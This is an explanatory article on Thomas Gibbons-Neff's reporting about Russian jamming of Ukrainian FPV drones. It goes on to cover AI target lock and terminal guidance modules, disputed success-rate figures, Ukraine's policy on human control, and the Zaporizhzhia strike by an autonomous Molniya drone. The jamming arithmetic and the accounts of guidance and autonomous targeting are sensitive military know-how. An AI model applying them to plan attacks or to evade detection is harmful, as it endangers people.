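# Thomas Gibbons-Neff's reporting on jamming and AI-assisted drones in Ukraine

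## What did Thomas Gibbons-Neff report about drones and jamming?

Thomas Gibbons-Neff is an American journalist and former Marine infantryman who covered the war in Ukraine for *The New York Times*. His only traceable article on attack drones is *Jamming*, which he wrote with Yurii Shyvala from the eastern front and which the paper published on 12 March 2024. Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala (2024) described how Russian units were breaking the radio links between Ukrainian drones and their pilots, and what this meant for an army already short of artillery shells. The article also circulates under the title *Electronic Warfare Reshapes Ukraine's Battles*.

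Drone makers have responded to jamming partly with machine vision, software that finds or follows objects in a camera image and can steer a drone after its radio link fails. The article covers the problem that made this software attractive, which is mostly one of radio and distance, but does not mention machine vision itself.

### How jamming separates a drone from its pilot

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies using video from its camera. In Ukraine it often carries explosives and blows up on its target. A radio control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and a separate video link carries the camera picture back. Losing the control link cuts off the pilot's commands, while losing the video link leaves the pilot unable to see where the drone is going, even if commands still get through.

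Jamming means drowning out a radio signal by transmitting more strongly on the same frequency. A simple jammer fills a band with noise. Panella (2025), writing for Business Insider, reported that everything is normal for pilots until they suddenly lose both the controls and the picture. According to the Center for Public Integrity, more elaborate jammers first scan the area for signals and compare them with known patterns, then transmit on the matching frequency. People can also do part of this work. Euromaidan Press (2025) interviewed a Ukrainian crew in which one soldier handles the video intercepted from a Russian drone, another tracks the drone's position and a third jams it.

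How well any of this works depends heavily on where everybody is standing. In free space the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter, so twice the distance leaves a quarter of the power. If the antennas are alike, the strength of the jamming relative to the pilot's signal, measured at the drone, is

J/S = (P_jammer / P_pilot) × (d_pilot / d_jammer)²

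where P is the power of each transmitter and d is its distance from the drone.

Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot is 10 kilometres from the target, the jammer is beside the target, and each transmits 1 watt. When the drone is halfway there, the two signals reach it equally strong. At 1 kilometre from the target, the drone is 9 kilometres from the pilot, so the jamming is 81 times stronger than the pilot's signal. At 100 metres, it is 99², or about 9,800, times stronger. To match the jammer there, the pilot would need a transmitter of nearly 10 kilowatts, which is too much for a small drone team to carry to a dugout. If the jammer has nine times the pilot's power, the signals are equal at 2.5 kilometres from the pilot instead of 5.

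The distances are different for the video link because its receiver is on the ground with the pilot. The jammer stays 10 kilometres from that receiver throughout the flight, while the drone moves farther away. If the drone and the jammer each transmit at 1 watt, the video signal is 100 times stronger than the jammer's noise when the drone is 1 kilometre out, but only as strong as the noise when the drone reaches the target. At that point, a 10-watt jammer's noise would be ten times stronger than the video signal.

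Hills, trees and directional antennas change all of these figures, and radios differ in how much noise they tolerate. A relay also helps, because placing it 5 kilometres from the target rather than 10 quadruples the strength of the control signal there. But both links are at their worst in the last stretch of the flight, when a small steering error can make the drone miss.

### Three flights near Kreminna

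The article's main scene closely fits this pattern. A Ukrainian soldier with the call sign DJ was flying a drone from an underground outpost a few miles behind the front, outside the eastern town of Kreminna. The drone's video blurred and then went black, and he swore and pulled off his headset.

DJ belonged to a small team in the Bureviy Brigade, a national guard unit. The team had set up in the ruins of a farmhouse with antennas, relays, a laptop, a Starlink satellite internet connection and cheap Chinese-made quadcopters. Each drone carried about three pounds of explosives and flew at more than 60 miles per hour.

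Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala followed three missions. The first two targeted Russian vehicles, and Russian jamming ended both. The third targeted a grenade launcher in a trench. Jamming cut the 500-dollar drone's signal about a dozen yards from the target, and the drone exploded in a tree above the trench. The article counts the attack as a partial success. At 60 miles per hour, a drone covers a dozen yards in less than half a second, so the pilot had flown nearly the whole way but still could not place the charge where he wanted it.

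Three flights by one team are too few to establish a failure rate, and the article doesn't include figures for drones launched and lost. Its broader claim that bad days were beginning to outnumber good ones is based on what soldiers told the reporters.

### Equipment, coordination and crowded frequencies

Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala wrote that Russia had the advantage because it had more jamming equipment, which could overpower Ukrainian signals on their own frequencies, and because its units coordinated better with one another.

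The second reason is that a jammer affects every receiver on its frequency, including those of its own side, so an army that jams freely will bring down its own drones. The Russian military avoided this by coordinating flight paths with its jamming. Its system was top-down, with heavy military oversight, and the article notes that this made Russian drones less varied in type and tactics, and therefore more predictable. Ukraine's drone effort drew much of its money and equipment from groups outside the military, including people in the country's IT sector, and each unit tried out its own technology. This helped units experiment but made it hard to decide who could use which frequency and when.

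Ukrainian units interfered with each other even where no Russian jammer was operating. FPV drones sent their pictures by analogue radio, and many arrived set to the same frequency. An analogue receiver shows any strong signal on its channel, so some pilots lost their own drone's picture and saw the view from someone else's. Changing the frequency in the drone's software often required a soldier who could code. A technician with the call sign Dev ranked this crowding as the second-biggest problem, after Russian jamming, and said there were no free channels left.

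President Volodymyr Zelensky had created the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military, the month before the article appeared, partly to improve cooperation among FPV units. By August 2025, at least some units were coordinating locally. The jamming crew that Euromaidan Press interviewed left certain frequencies alone because Ukrainian drone pilots had asked it to, but this local agreement is weak evidence of whether the army as a whole had solved the problem.

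Russian jamming was also uneven along a front of more than 600 miles, and soldiers told the reporters that Russian armoured vehicles were often easy targets because most carried no jammer. This matters partly because of the distance rule. A vehicle without a jammer depends on one that may be kilometres away, which loses most of the advantage of being close to the incoming drone.

Neither side kept an advantage for long. Ukrainian troops said that when one army changed its frequencies or jamming devices, the other caught up within weeks or months. Babay, a sergeant in charge of a drone platoon, called it a constant arms race and expected the Russians to have to invent new defences in their turn. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military drones at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation in Virginia, said that both sides had been quick to pick up the other's FPV developments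 and tactics, and that the technology was maturing rapidly on both. This is somewhat at odds with the article's emphasis on Russian superiority. Both could be true if Russia led in jamming in early 2024 while neither army led for long in the design and use of drones, but Bendett's quoted remarks do not show whether this was so.

### Drones in place of shells

Jamming hurt Ukraine more than it would have hurt a better-supplied army. In 2023 Ukraine had gained an advantage in the drone war by fielding FPV drones in large numbers. When its artillery ammunition ran low in the autumn and winter of 2023–24, units used the drones as guided projectiles to harass Russian trenches and vehicles, saving shells for stopping ground attacks. Dyadya, a drone operator in the 63rd Mechanized Brigade, called them mobile artillery, with the reach of a mortar and much better accuracy.

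Drones could not fully replace artillery. Artillery is useful partly because it is imprecise. A barrage spreads explosives and fragments over a wide area and disrupts everything in it, which one or two drones cannot do. Drones also fly badly in fog and rain, and Russian troops used such weather to advance. When jamming stopped an FPV drone, it took away a weapon that was already a substitute for artillery.

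Replacement drones were scarce. A drone company commander with the call sign Chef said his unit flew about 20 to 30 FPV missions a day, depending on supply, and that nearly all of its drones came from volunteers' donations. The government had sent a handful in July 2023 and some more in December. Meanwhile, Russia was producing drones on an industrial scale. Chef did not think FPV drones alone could win the war, with or without jamming.

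### The basis of the article, and the later bylines

Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala drew on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, commanders and military analysts, and on what they saw at the front. Dzvinka Pinchuk contributed reporting. The soldiers went by their call signs, as military protocol required. The reporting is good evidence of how Ukrainian drone crews experienced jamming, and several of them, in different units and jobs, described the same difficulties. Because the article quotes no Russian soldier and gives no inventory of jammers, it is weaker evidence on the Russian side of the comparison. Its account of Russian coordination comes from opponents and outside analysts.

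The article also describes only one moment in a contest that, according to the article, changed every few weeks or months. It does not discuss target lock, in which the drone's software keeps following an object that a person has marked in the picture. The Kyiv Independent has since described that feature as "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones.

Gibbons-Neff had left the Ukraine beat by early 2025. He told The Reload (2025), a publication about guns in America, that he had covered the war "on and off for two years" and had recently begun reporting on American gun culture. That March, the *Times* published *A Thousand Snipers in the Sky* (Santora, Jakes and colleagues, 2025), a long account of the drone war, and he is not among the five reporters in its byline. Colleagues wrote the paper's reporting on autonomy in weapons: Paul Mozur and Adam Satariano in 2024, C.J. Chivers in a December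 2025 article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, and Maria Varenikova and Andrew E. Kramer in 2026. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) describes the interceptors that Ukraine uses against Russian drones. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports on a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

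## How does a drone finish an attack without its pilot, and how well does it work?

A drone can finish an attack alone if its pilot marks the target before the radio links fail. Software then follows the marked object from one video frame to the next (target lock), and an onboard computer steers the drone towards it (terminal guidance). Ukrainian crews have used this method to hit targets that jamming had protected. It is hard to establish how often it works, because most published success rates come from companies that sell the equipment or from interviews with people who make or use it.

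### From the mark to the impact

In *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025), C.J. Chivers describes a test he watched in western Ukraine. The unarmed FPV drone carried a module from NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance software but not drones. A pilot called Janusz climbed to about 200 feet, found a black SUV less than a mile away and placed a square cursor over it. A stabilized close-up of the SUV appeared in the corner of his screen. He chose "pixel lock", the company's name for target lock, and lifted his hands from the controller. The drone dived at the moving SUV until Janusz took back control at the last moment and turned it away. The driver tried for half an hour to shake off the drone but couldn't.

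Chivers pointed out that the test was easy. The car was slow and alone, it was daylight, and no branches or power lines were in the way.

During the dive, the computer repeatedly finds the target in the newest frame, compares its position with the drone's heading, and corrects the course. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes a similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. In that module, one algorithm tracks the target and another handles the flying, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves. All of this runs on the drone, so losing the control or video link does not stop it.

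The timing of the lock matters because jamming is often worst close to the target. According to CSIS, the portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment reach about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot can lock on from 500 metres while both links still work. At 60 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the drones near Kreminna, the drone then has to steer itself for about 19 seconds. Onboard steering also removes the delay caused by pilots seeing the picture late. That delay may be two or three seconds, in which a truck moving at 40 kilometres per hour travels 22 to 33 metres.

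Target lock doesn't work if the drone loses its links before the pilot has seen a target to mark. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area, but the pilot still needs a working video feed after that.

Chivers also described an attack on Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border, where a Russian drone team seemed to have moved into some warehouses. Jammers had stopped two ordinary quadcopters that another pilot flew at the warehouses. A pilot called Lipa then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Lipa locked on to one building, and the drone hit its outside wall despite losing its signal on the way down. It was unclear whether the strike hurt anyone inside.

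### Target lock, recognition and navigation

People who write about "AI drones" often mean any of three abilities, and a drone can have one without the others.

The simplest form of target lock follows a patch of pixels without identifying the object. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to the way a good camera keeps a moving subject in focus. The software can lose a truck that drives into shadow or behind trees, because the patch no longer looks the same.

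Recognition software is trained on labelled pictures to identify tanks, trucks and people. It can make a lock harder to lose, since the computer can search for a truck instead of the same pixels. It can also find objects for the pilot. With NORDA's standard module, Underdog, the pilot spots the object and places the marker by hand. According to InternetUA's *Українська NORDA Dynamics показала систему оптичної навігації для БПЛА* (2026), the company was preparing a new version in November 2026 that highlights nine classes of object while the link lasts. The pilot switches between them and authorises the strike.

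Terrain matching lets a drone navigate when satellite positioning fails. The drone's computer compares the ground below with stored satellite images to work out where it is. Some of Ukraine's long-range drones use this on flights into Russia. One of them, the Lyutyi, could fly parts of its route by itself, but CSIS found that an operator mostly steered the final approach. By contrast, a pilot flies an FPV drone with target lock for most of the journey, and its computer steers the final approach.

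### The Fourth Law and NORDA Dynamics

The Fourth Law, founded by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, makes the TFL-1, a module with a camera and a small computer that fits on common FPV drones. CSIS put its price at 50 to 100 dollars and The Kyiv Independent at about 70. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, citing an article in Le Monde, reported that the module takes over from the pilot for the last 400 to 500 metres and that about 20 brigades were using it by November 2025.

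That September, The Fourth Law and the drone maker Vyriy had started mass production of an FPV drone with the module built in. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* gave its price as 18,500 hryvnias, about 450 dollars at the time. DroneXL (2026) later reported the same module on another manufacturer's drone, the Kolibri, which has a range of more than 40 kilometres. That range comes partly from the Kolibri's radios, and the module still controls only the last part of the flight.

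Azhnyuk's claims for the TFL-1 vary. Hubina (2025), in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*, reported him saying that it made strikes two to four times more effective. In Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone final approach autonomy*, the company claimed two to five times. Azhnyuk also told The Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed hits rising from 20 to 80 percent. That fourfold rise fits both ranges, but it comes from a single brigade and was reported by the man who sells the module. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), he went as far as "10,000 times more effective", which is not a measured result.

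Nazar Bigun, a physicist, co-founded NORDA Dynamics in 2024 after hearing from pilots at the front that fewer of their drones were getting through. The company's early modules could lock on to a target from 400 metres. By summer 2025 the distance was 2,000 metres, or about 75 seconds of flight at 60 miles per hour. In 2026 the company gave the same distance for moving targets in good weather.

NORDA had sold more than 15,000 modules by autumn 2024, according to *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters story in The Christian Science Monitor. The New York Times put deliveries to front-line units at more than 50,000 by the end of 2025. Dmytro Vovchuk, NORDA's chief operating officer, told Reuters that the company could not always confirm a strike visually because of the heavy jamming around valuable targets. He was sure of hits on three tanks and many hits on supply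 targets. The jamming that makes the module useful also cuts the attacking drone's video, so a crew needs a second drone nearby to see what happened, as Lipa's crew had at Borysivka.

### What the crews found

Mex, a pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade, described his best result in Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025). He hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and said there was "absolutely no way" to do it without the guidance. He also said he can set the mark two or three kilometres from a car and the system will adjust to it. On that description, the software would fly the last 10 to 15 percent of a 20-kilometre attack.

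CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, described another strike from about 20 kilometres away, by a unit of the 13th Khartiia Brigade, in which the software stayed locked on the target despite a patchy radio link. Heorhii Volkov, the unit's commander, cautioned that trees confuse the software and that it has mistaken the glint of puddles for vehicles, so people have to double-check the automatic locks. A captain who brings new technology into the same brigade told Chivers that AI weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. A good pilot with a clear picture may well steer better than the software, but the software can keep steering after the pilot's screen goes black.

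Only Velhan's summary includes soldiers' accounts with numbers. In trials, all of the first 10 drones with the TFL-1 hit their targets. The Nemesis brigade later bought 100 modules, and a pilot with the call sign Jazz said that roughly half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded. With so few strikes, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). Still, chance alone would rarely produce such a wide gap between trials and combat, so the trials were probably easier.

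### The CSIS figures

Writing for CSIS, Bondar gave much higher figures than Jazz. She wrote that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that crews can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

The average number of drones needed per hit can be calculated from the hit rate. If every drone has the same chance p of hitting, and one drone's result does not affect the next, that average is 1/p.

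| Drones | Success rate | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Without guidance (CSIS) | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Without guidance, highly skilled pilots (CSIS) | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| With guidance, first 20 Nemesis strikes (Velhan) | about 50% | 2 |
| With guidance (CSIS) | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 |

Eight or nine drones per target corresponds to a success rate of 11 to 12.5 percent, which is consistent with the reported starting rate. A three- or four-fold improvement to 70 or 80 percent requires a starting rate of about 20 percent, since the same rise from 10 percent would be seven- or eight-fold. For highly skilled pilots the gain would be much smaller, between 1.4 and 2.7 times, because the software replaces skill that novices lack. This is consistent with what instructors and manufacturers told CSIS, that new pilots can learn to use the guidance in a day or less.

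An unlucky crew may also need more drones than the average. At a 12 percent hit rate, a crew that sends nine drones has only a 68 percent chance of at least one hit, compared with 94 percent for a crew that sends two drones at a 75 percent hit rate.

Bondar got these numbers from interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She wrote that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, but she cites no controlled trial or count of strikes to support them. Some interviewees sell guidance systems, and a figure of about 80 percent was already circulating because a Ukrainian official had predicted it to Reuters in July 2024. This may partly explain why the interviewees agreed. Bondar later told The Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk of AI in Ukrainian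 drones.

A strike can also count as a success in these figures without destroying the vehicle. The operators CSIS interviewed expected the drone to land within a "reasonable" radius, close enough to hit a tank or trench but not precise enough to hit the tank's weakest point.

The modules would be worth buying even if they were far less effective. A 70-dollar module adds 14 percent to the cost of a 500-dollar drone like the one that exploded above the trench near Kreminna, and pays for itself if it raises the success rate from 20 to 23 percent. At Jazz's success rate of about half, each hit would cost about 1,140 dollars in drones and modules, compared with 2,500 dollars for unguided drones at 20 percent.

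### How many drones have it

Three months after Bondar's report, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. The institute, a research group in Washington, worked mainly from published statements and combat footage. It cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and still called it "raw". In this manufacturer's experience, terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to bring quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. The drones also had trouble following moving targets. In 2024, another drone maker had attributed part of the difficulty to Russian jammers, which stood along the front line rather than near the targets and made it hard for pilots to stay connected to a drone after launch.

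The two reports agree on scale. CSIS counted 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024, or half of one percent of a total of nearly 2 million. Bondar said in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that the real number of AI-enhanced drones could be much higher, and NORDA's sales of 15,000 units by that autumn suggest it was. The reports are much harder to reconcile on performance, because the 70 to 80 percent success rate CSIS gives is too high for a mediocre drone. That rate may describe flights that got within locking distance, while the manufacturer may also have been considering those that never did, but neither report separates the two.

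Bondar estimated that Ukraine's military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025) gives the year's total, and NORDA's 50,000 modules would equip less than 2 percent of those drones. Pavlov and Hunder reported dozens of Ukrainian guidance systems, some of them on thousands of drones, and the German company Helsing had orders for 4,000 of its HF-1 drones and 6,000 of the newer HX-2, according to the broadcaster DW. Even with these suppliers included, the total looks well short of half. At the end of 2025, Chivers wrote that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

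Use grew in 2026, though more slowly than Azhnyuk had expected. In autumn 2025 the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported that he expected most front-line drones to have such systems within six to nine months. In spring 2026 a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard with the call sign Walrus said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides had the capability but that it was "not widely employed". He expected wider adoption within 18 months. His account seems to conflict with The Kyiv Independent's phrase "fairly standard issue", unless the phrase meant that a unit could readily get such drones, not that most of its drones had the software. By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were flying The Fourth Law's own drone, according to NPR.

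### Russian guidance

Russia was the first to field machine vision, in the second half of 2023, on the Lancet-3, an attack drone larger than an FPV, but it worked poorly. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Breaking Defense reported that Russia then apparently dropped the feature.

Russia kept working on other drones. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that they said could strike by itself once an operator had chosen the target. Velhan cited Ukrainian experts who believed that the V2U, a drone with partly autonomous navigation and a reported range of 100 kilometres, was also entering mass production. Conflict Armament Research, which investigates the origins of weapons, has found AI features in downed Russian drones. Merlin Hipp, whose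 German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that data from drones made by ZALA, the Lancet's manufacturer, showed the software getting "better and better". Volkov thought the two armies were roughly even.

Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. She added that some Russian designs can now find and select targets without an operator, which goes well beyond target lock.

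### Small computers, cheap cameras and cable

Many of target lock's limits come from hardware. A National Guard programmer known as Jack told Euromaidan Press that a lock often depends on how many pixels the target fills. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces a picture 640 pixels wide, the picture covers 1,000 metres from side to side at a distance of 500 metres. A seven-metre truck would then fill four or five pixels across, and a person less than one. A higher-resolution sensor or a longer lens would help, but good cameras, especially thermal ones, are expensive, and a successful attack destroys the camera along with the drone.

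Better software needs a bigger computer, which adds weight and uses power that could have gone into explosives or range. The training pictures are also poor, because most of Ukraine's footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. An officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests the software regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. When the software fails to recognise a target, the pilot can mark it by hand. Bad weather affects everything that depends on a camera. At a test The Kyiv Independent attended, light rain blurred an attack drone's lens and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and found the target car.

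Fibre-optic drones avoid most of these problems. They trail a thin cable that carries the commands and the picture, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies had turned to them while machine vision was still unreliable. Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency delivered 374,000 in 2025, and by April 2026 its deliveries for the year had already passed 92 percent of that total, according to Euromaidan Press (*Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front*, 2026). Vivdych (*20% to 70%*, 2026) reported that in the National Guard, which includes Lipa's brigade, cable drones had risen from about a fifth of all drones in use to 70 percent by September 2026.

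## How much does the human operator still decide?

In most drone attacks in Ukraine, a person still chooses the target. Attacks differ in how long before the explosion that person makes the last decision and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end | Who can call off the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot flies to impact | The pilot | The pilot | The pilot, while both links work |
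| A pilot marks the target and software finishes | The pilot | Software | The pilot, if the links survive |
| A person sets an area or general objective | Software | Software | Nobody, if the drone has no link |

A pilot who flies the drone all the way to impact can turn away if a targeted truck turns out to be an ambulance or a child steps into the road. With target lock, the pilot still selects the target, as the head of The Fourth Law's test team stressed to NPR, but may have to decide earlier whether to strike.

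A pilot can cancel a lock, as Janusz did in the test that Chivers watched, but only while the link works, and crews use target lock because they expect to lose the link. A pilot who approves an attack on a vehicle doesn't know who will be standing beside it at impact. After a lock at 500 metres, the drone takes about 19 seconds to hit, which is enough time for someone to walk 26 metres. After a lock at 2,000 metres, someone could walk 105 metres.

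When a drone selects its own targets, the software picks which object to attack. A person still decides where to send the drone and what kinds of target it may hit, though these limits can be very loose. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist about a test from about mid-2024. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Ten quadcopters with no link to a pilot flew towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Operators later inspected the area with piloted drones and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* described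 Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence for those deaths.

Some weapons fall between target lock and free search. *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) quotes the ministry on drones that fly more than 50 kilometres behind the front. When one attacks an air defence position, its software finds the launcher or radar, "automatically designates the target" and steers the dive. Somebody has chosen the kind of target, and presumably the site, but the software chooses the particular launcher or radar. The ministry did not mention an operator approving that choice.

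### Ukraine's stated policy and the tests in Crimea

Ukraine's official position is that a human must decide on any strike. The Ministry of Defence wrote in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". The same announcement described a test in which drones had to hit a moving armoured vehicle in "fully autonomous mode", with the pilot's hands off the controls. "Fully autonomous" seems to refer to the steering there. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, also said that Ukraine was not building fully autonomous weapons and that a human makes the final decision, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*.

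It is less clear what the rule requires. UNITED24 Media reported that the ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of interception, but also that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the ministry has an internal rule but the country has no broader policy. Gerald Mako, who researches military AI at Cambridge, described a stricter rule in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), writing that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of interception. Read literally, that would ban the terminal guidance that the ministry tests and recommends for purchase. Even the rule UNITED24 Media reported is hard to reconcile with target lock, because a pilot who loses the video link can verify the target only before the final stage.

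Mykhailo Fedorov, the politician most closely associated with Ukraine's drone programme, had long wanted drones to be more autonomous. In July 2025, as minister for digital transformation, he told RBC-Ukraine that fully autonomous drones might still be years away. He became defence minister in January 2026. By the end of July, he had told Kramer (2026), for *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous drone in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. The drone chose its own targets and had no radio connection to a pilot, but it was not in mass production.

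President Zelensky had dismissed Fedorov about two weeks before the interview, so the statement was not government policy. But Fedorov had run the ministry until then and was well placed to know. He was also an enthusiast, and named this weapon among the technologies he might work on if he moved to the private sector. Kramer's article does not give the number of strikes, their targets or their results. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) noted that there were no reports of deaths from the strikes.

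Whether the tests broke Ukraine's rule depends on what "the decision to carry out a strike" means. The drones in Crimea broke the rule if the phrase refers to choosing the object to hit. They complied if it refers to deciding to send a drone, as did the quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, but that reading would forbid almost nothing because a person launches every drone. Ukraine could still argue that testing a weapon is different from fielding it. Tsvok's assurance that Ukraine is not building fully autonomous weapons is harder to reconcile with Fedorov's account.

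### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine wounded. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing autonomous versions over the city since May. Ukrainian interceptors first brought some down in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). Three days before the petrol station attack, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, warned that conventional drone detectors might miss them. Detectors that rely on radio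 signals cannot pick up a drone that sends none. Kostenko (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, attributed the report of mass use to Serhiy Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist known as "Flash". The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 16, 2026* (2026) noted that he advised the defence ministry until Fedorov's dismissal, so he was not an independent observer.

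The New York Times reported on 24 August that AI had guided the drone. It relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that hit the city. Meduza set out their main findings:

- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
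- The drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robotics and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer was not encrypted. Experts could view its stored pictures of the terrain and read code that showed what kinds of target the software had learned to recognise and attack.

The Ukrainians inferred from this that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software would pick its final target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the software had learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and blew up nearby without reaching the tanks.

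Reporters saw only part of this evidence. Ukrainian officials showed them the wreckage of two other drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were Jetson Orins. It said it did not sell them in Russia and could not track every resold device. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The claims about what that drone was and what the code contained therefore depend on the word of Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country was under attack from these drones.

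There is also some doubt about which computer they read. Meduza reported that the unencrypted computer was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider described the Jetson Orins as coming from the wreckage of other drones.

If the findings are accurate, they are strong evidence that nobody was steering. Radio silence alone would not prove this, because a drone can receive commands without transmitting, but it needs an antenna to receive them. An operator could also steer a drone without radio through a fibre-optic cable, though the published accounts do not mention one.

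The evidence that software chose the target is weaker. A drone that followed stored terrain pictures to a fixed point would also be silent and have no antennas. The code suggests that the software could do more than this, but doesn't show whether it did on this flight. The drone exploded short of the station, so the place of impact does not reveal which object it had selected, if any.

There is also no sign that the software mistook the three people for a target. According to the Ukrainian account, a person chose a petrol station, the software was meant to find the tanks, and the people died because they were near where the drone blew up. A pilot might have killed them too, but one with a working video link could have seen them and turned away.

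Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts "believe" these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a person approving the attack, and this wording fits the evidence better.

### The case for more autonomy

Fedorov mainly argues that machines can replace soldiers. "Robots and drones should be doing the fighting wherever possible," he told Kramer, because that saves soldiers' lives. Drone crews are in particular danger because a Russian unit, Rubicon, has the task of finding and attacking them. Some senior Ukrainian generals called Fedorov's ideas fanciful or naive. The Red Cross and other groups object because they want humans to interpret the law on who may be killed.

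Protecting drone crews does not by itself require software to choose targets. Fedorov also told RBC-Ukraine that he wanted operators to control battlefield drones from any city in the country. A pilot in Lviv would be far safer than one in a dugout and could still pick every target. But remote control needs a link to the drone, which jamming can break, so the argument that autonomous targeting protects soldiers depends heavily on the argument about jamming.

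Kramer wrote in The New York Times' *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026) that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of radio range. Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that approving every strike requires a working link, enough time and an operator with attention to spare. Crews near the front often lack all three. Carey added that an operator who approves the software's targets within seconds is not exercising judgment. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine.

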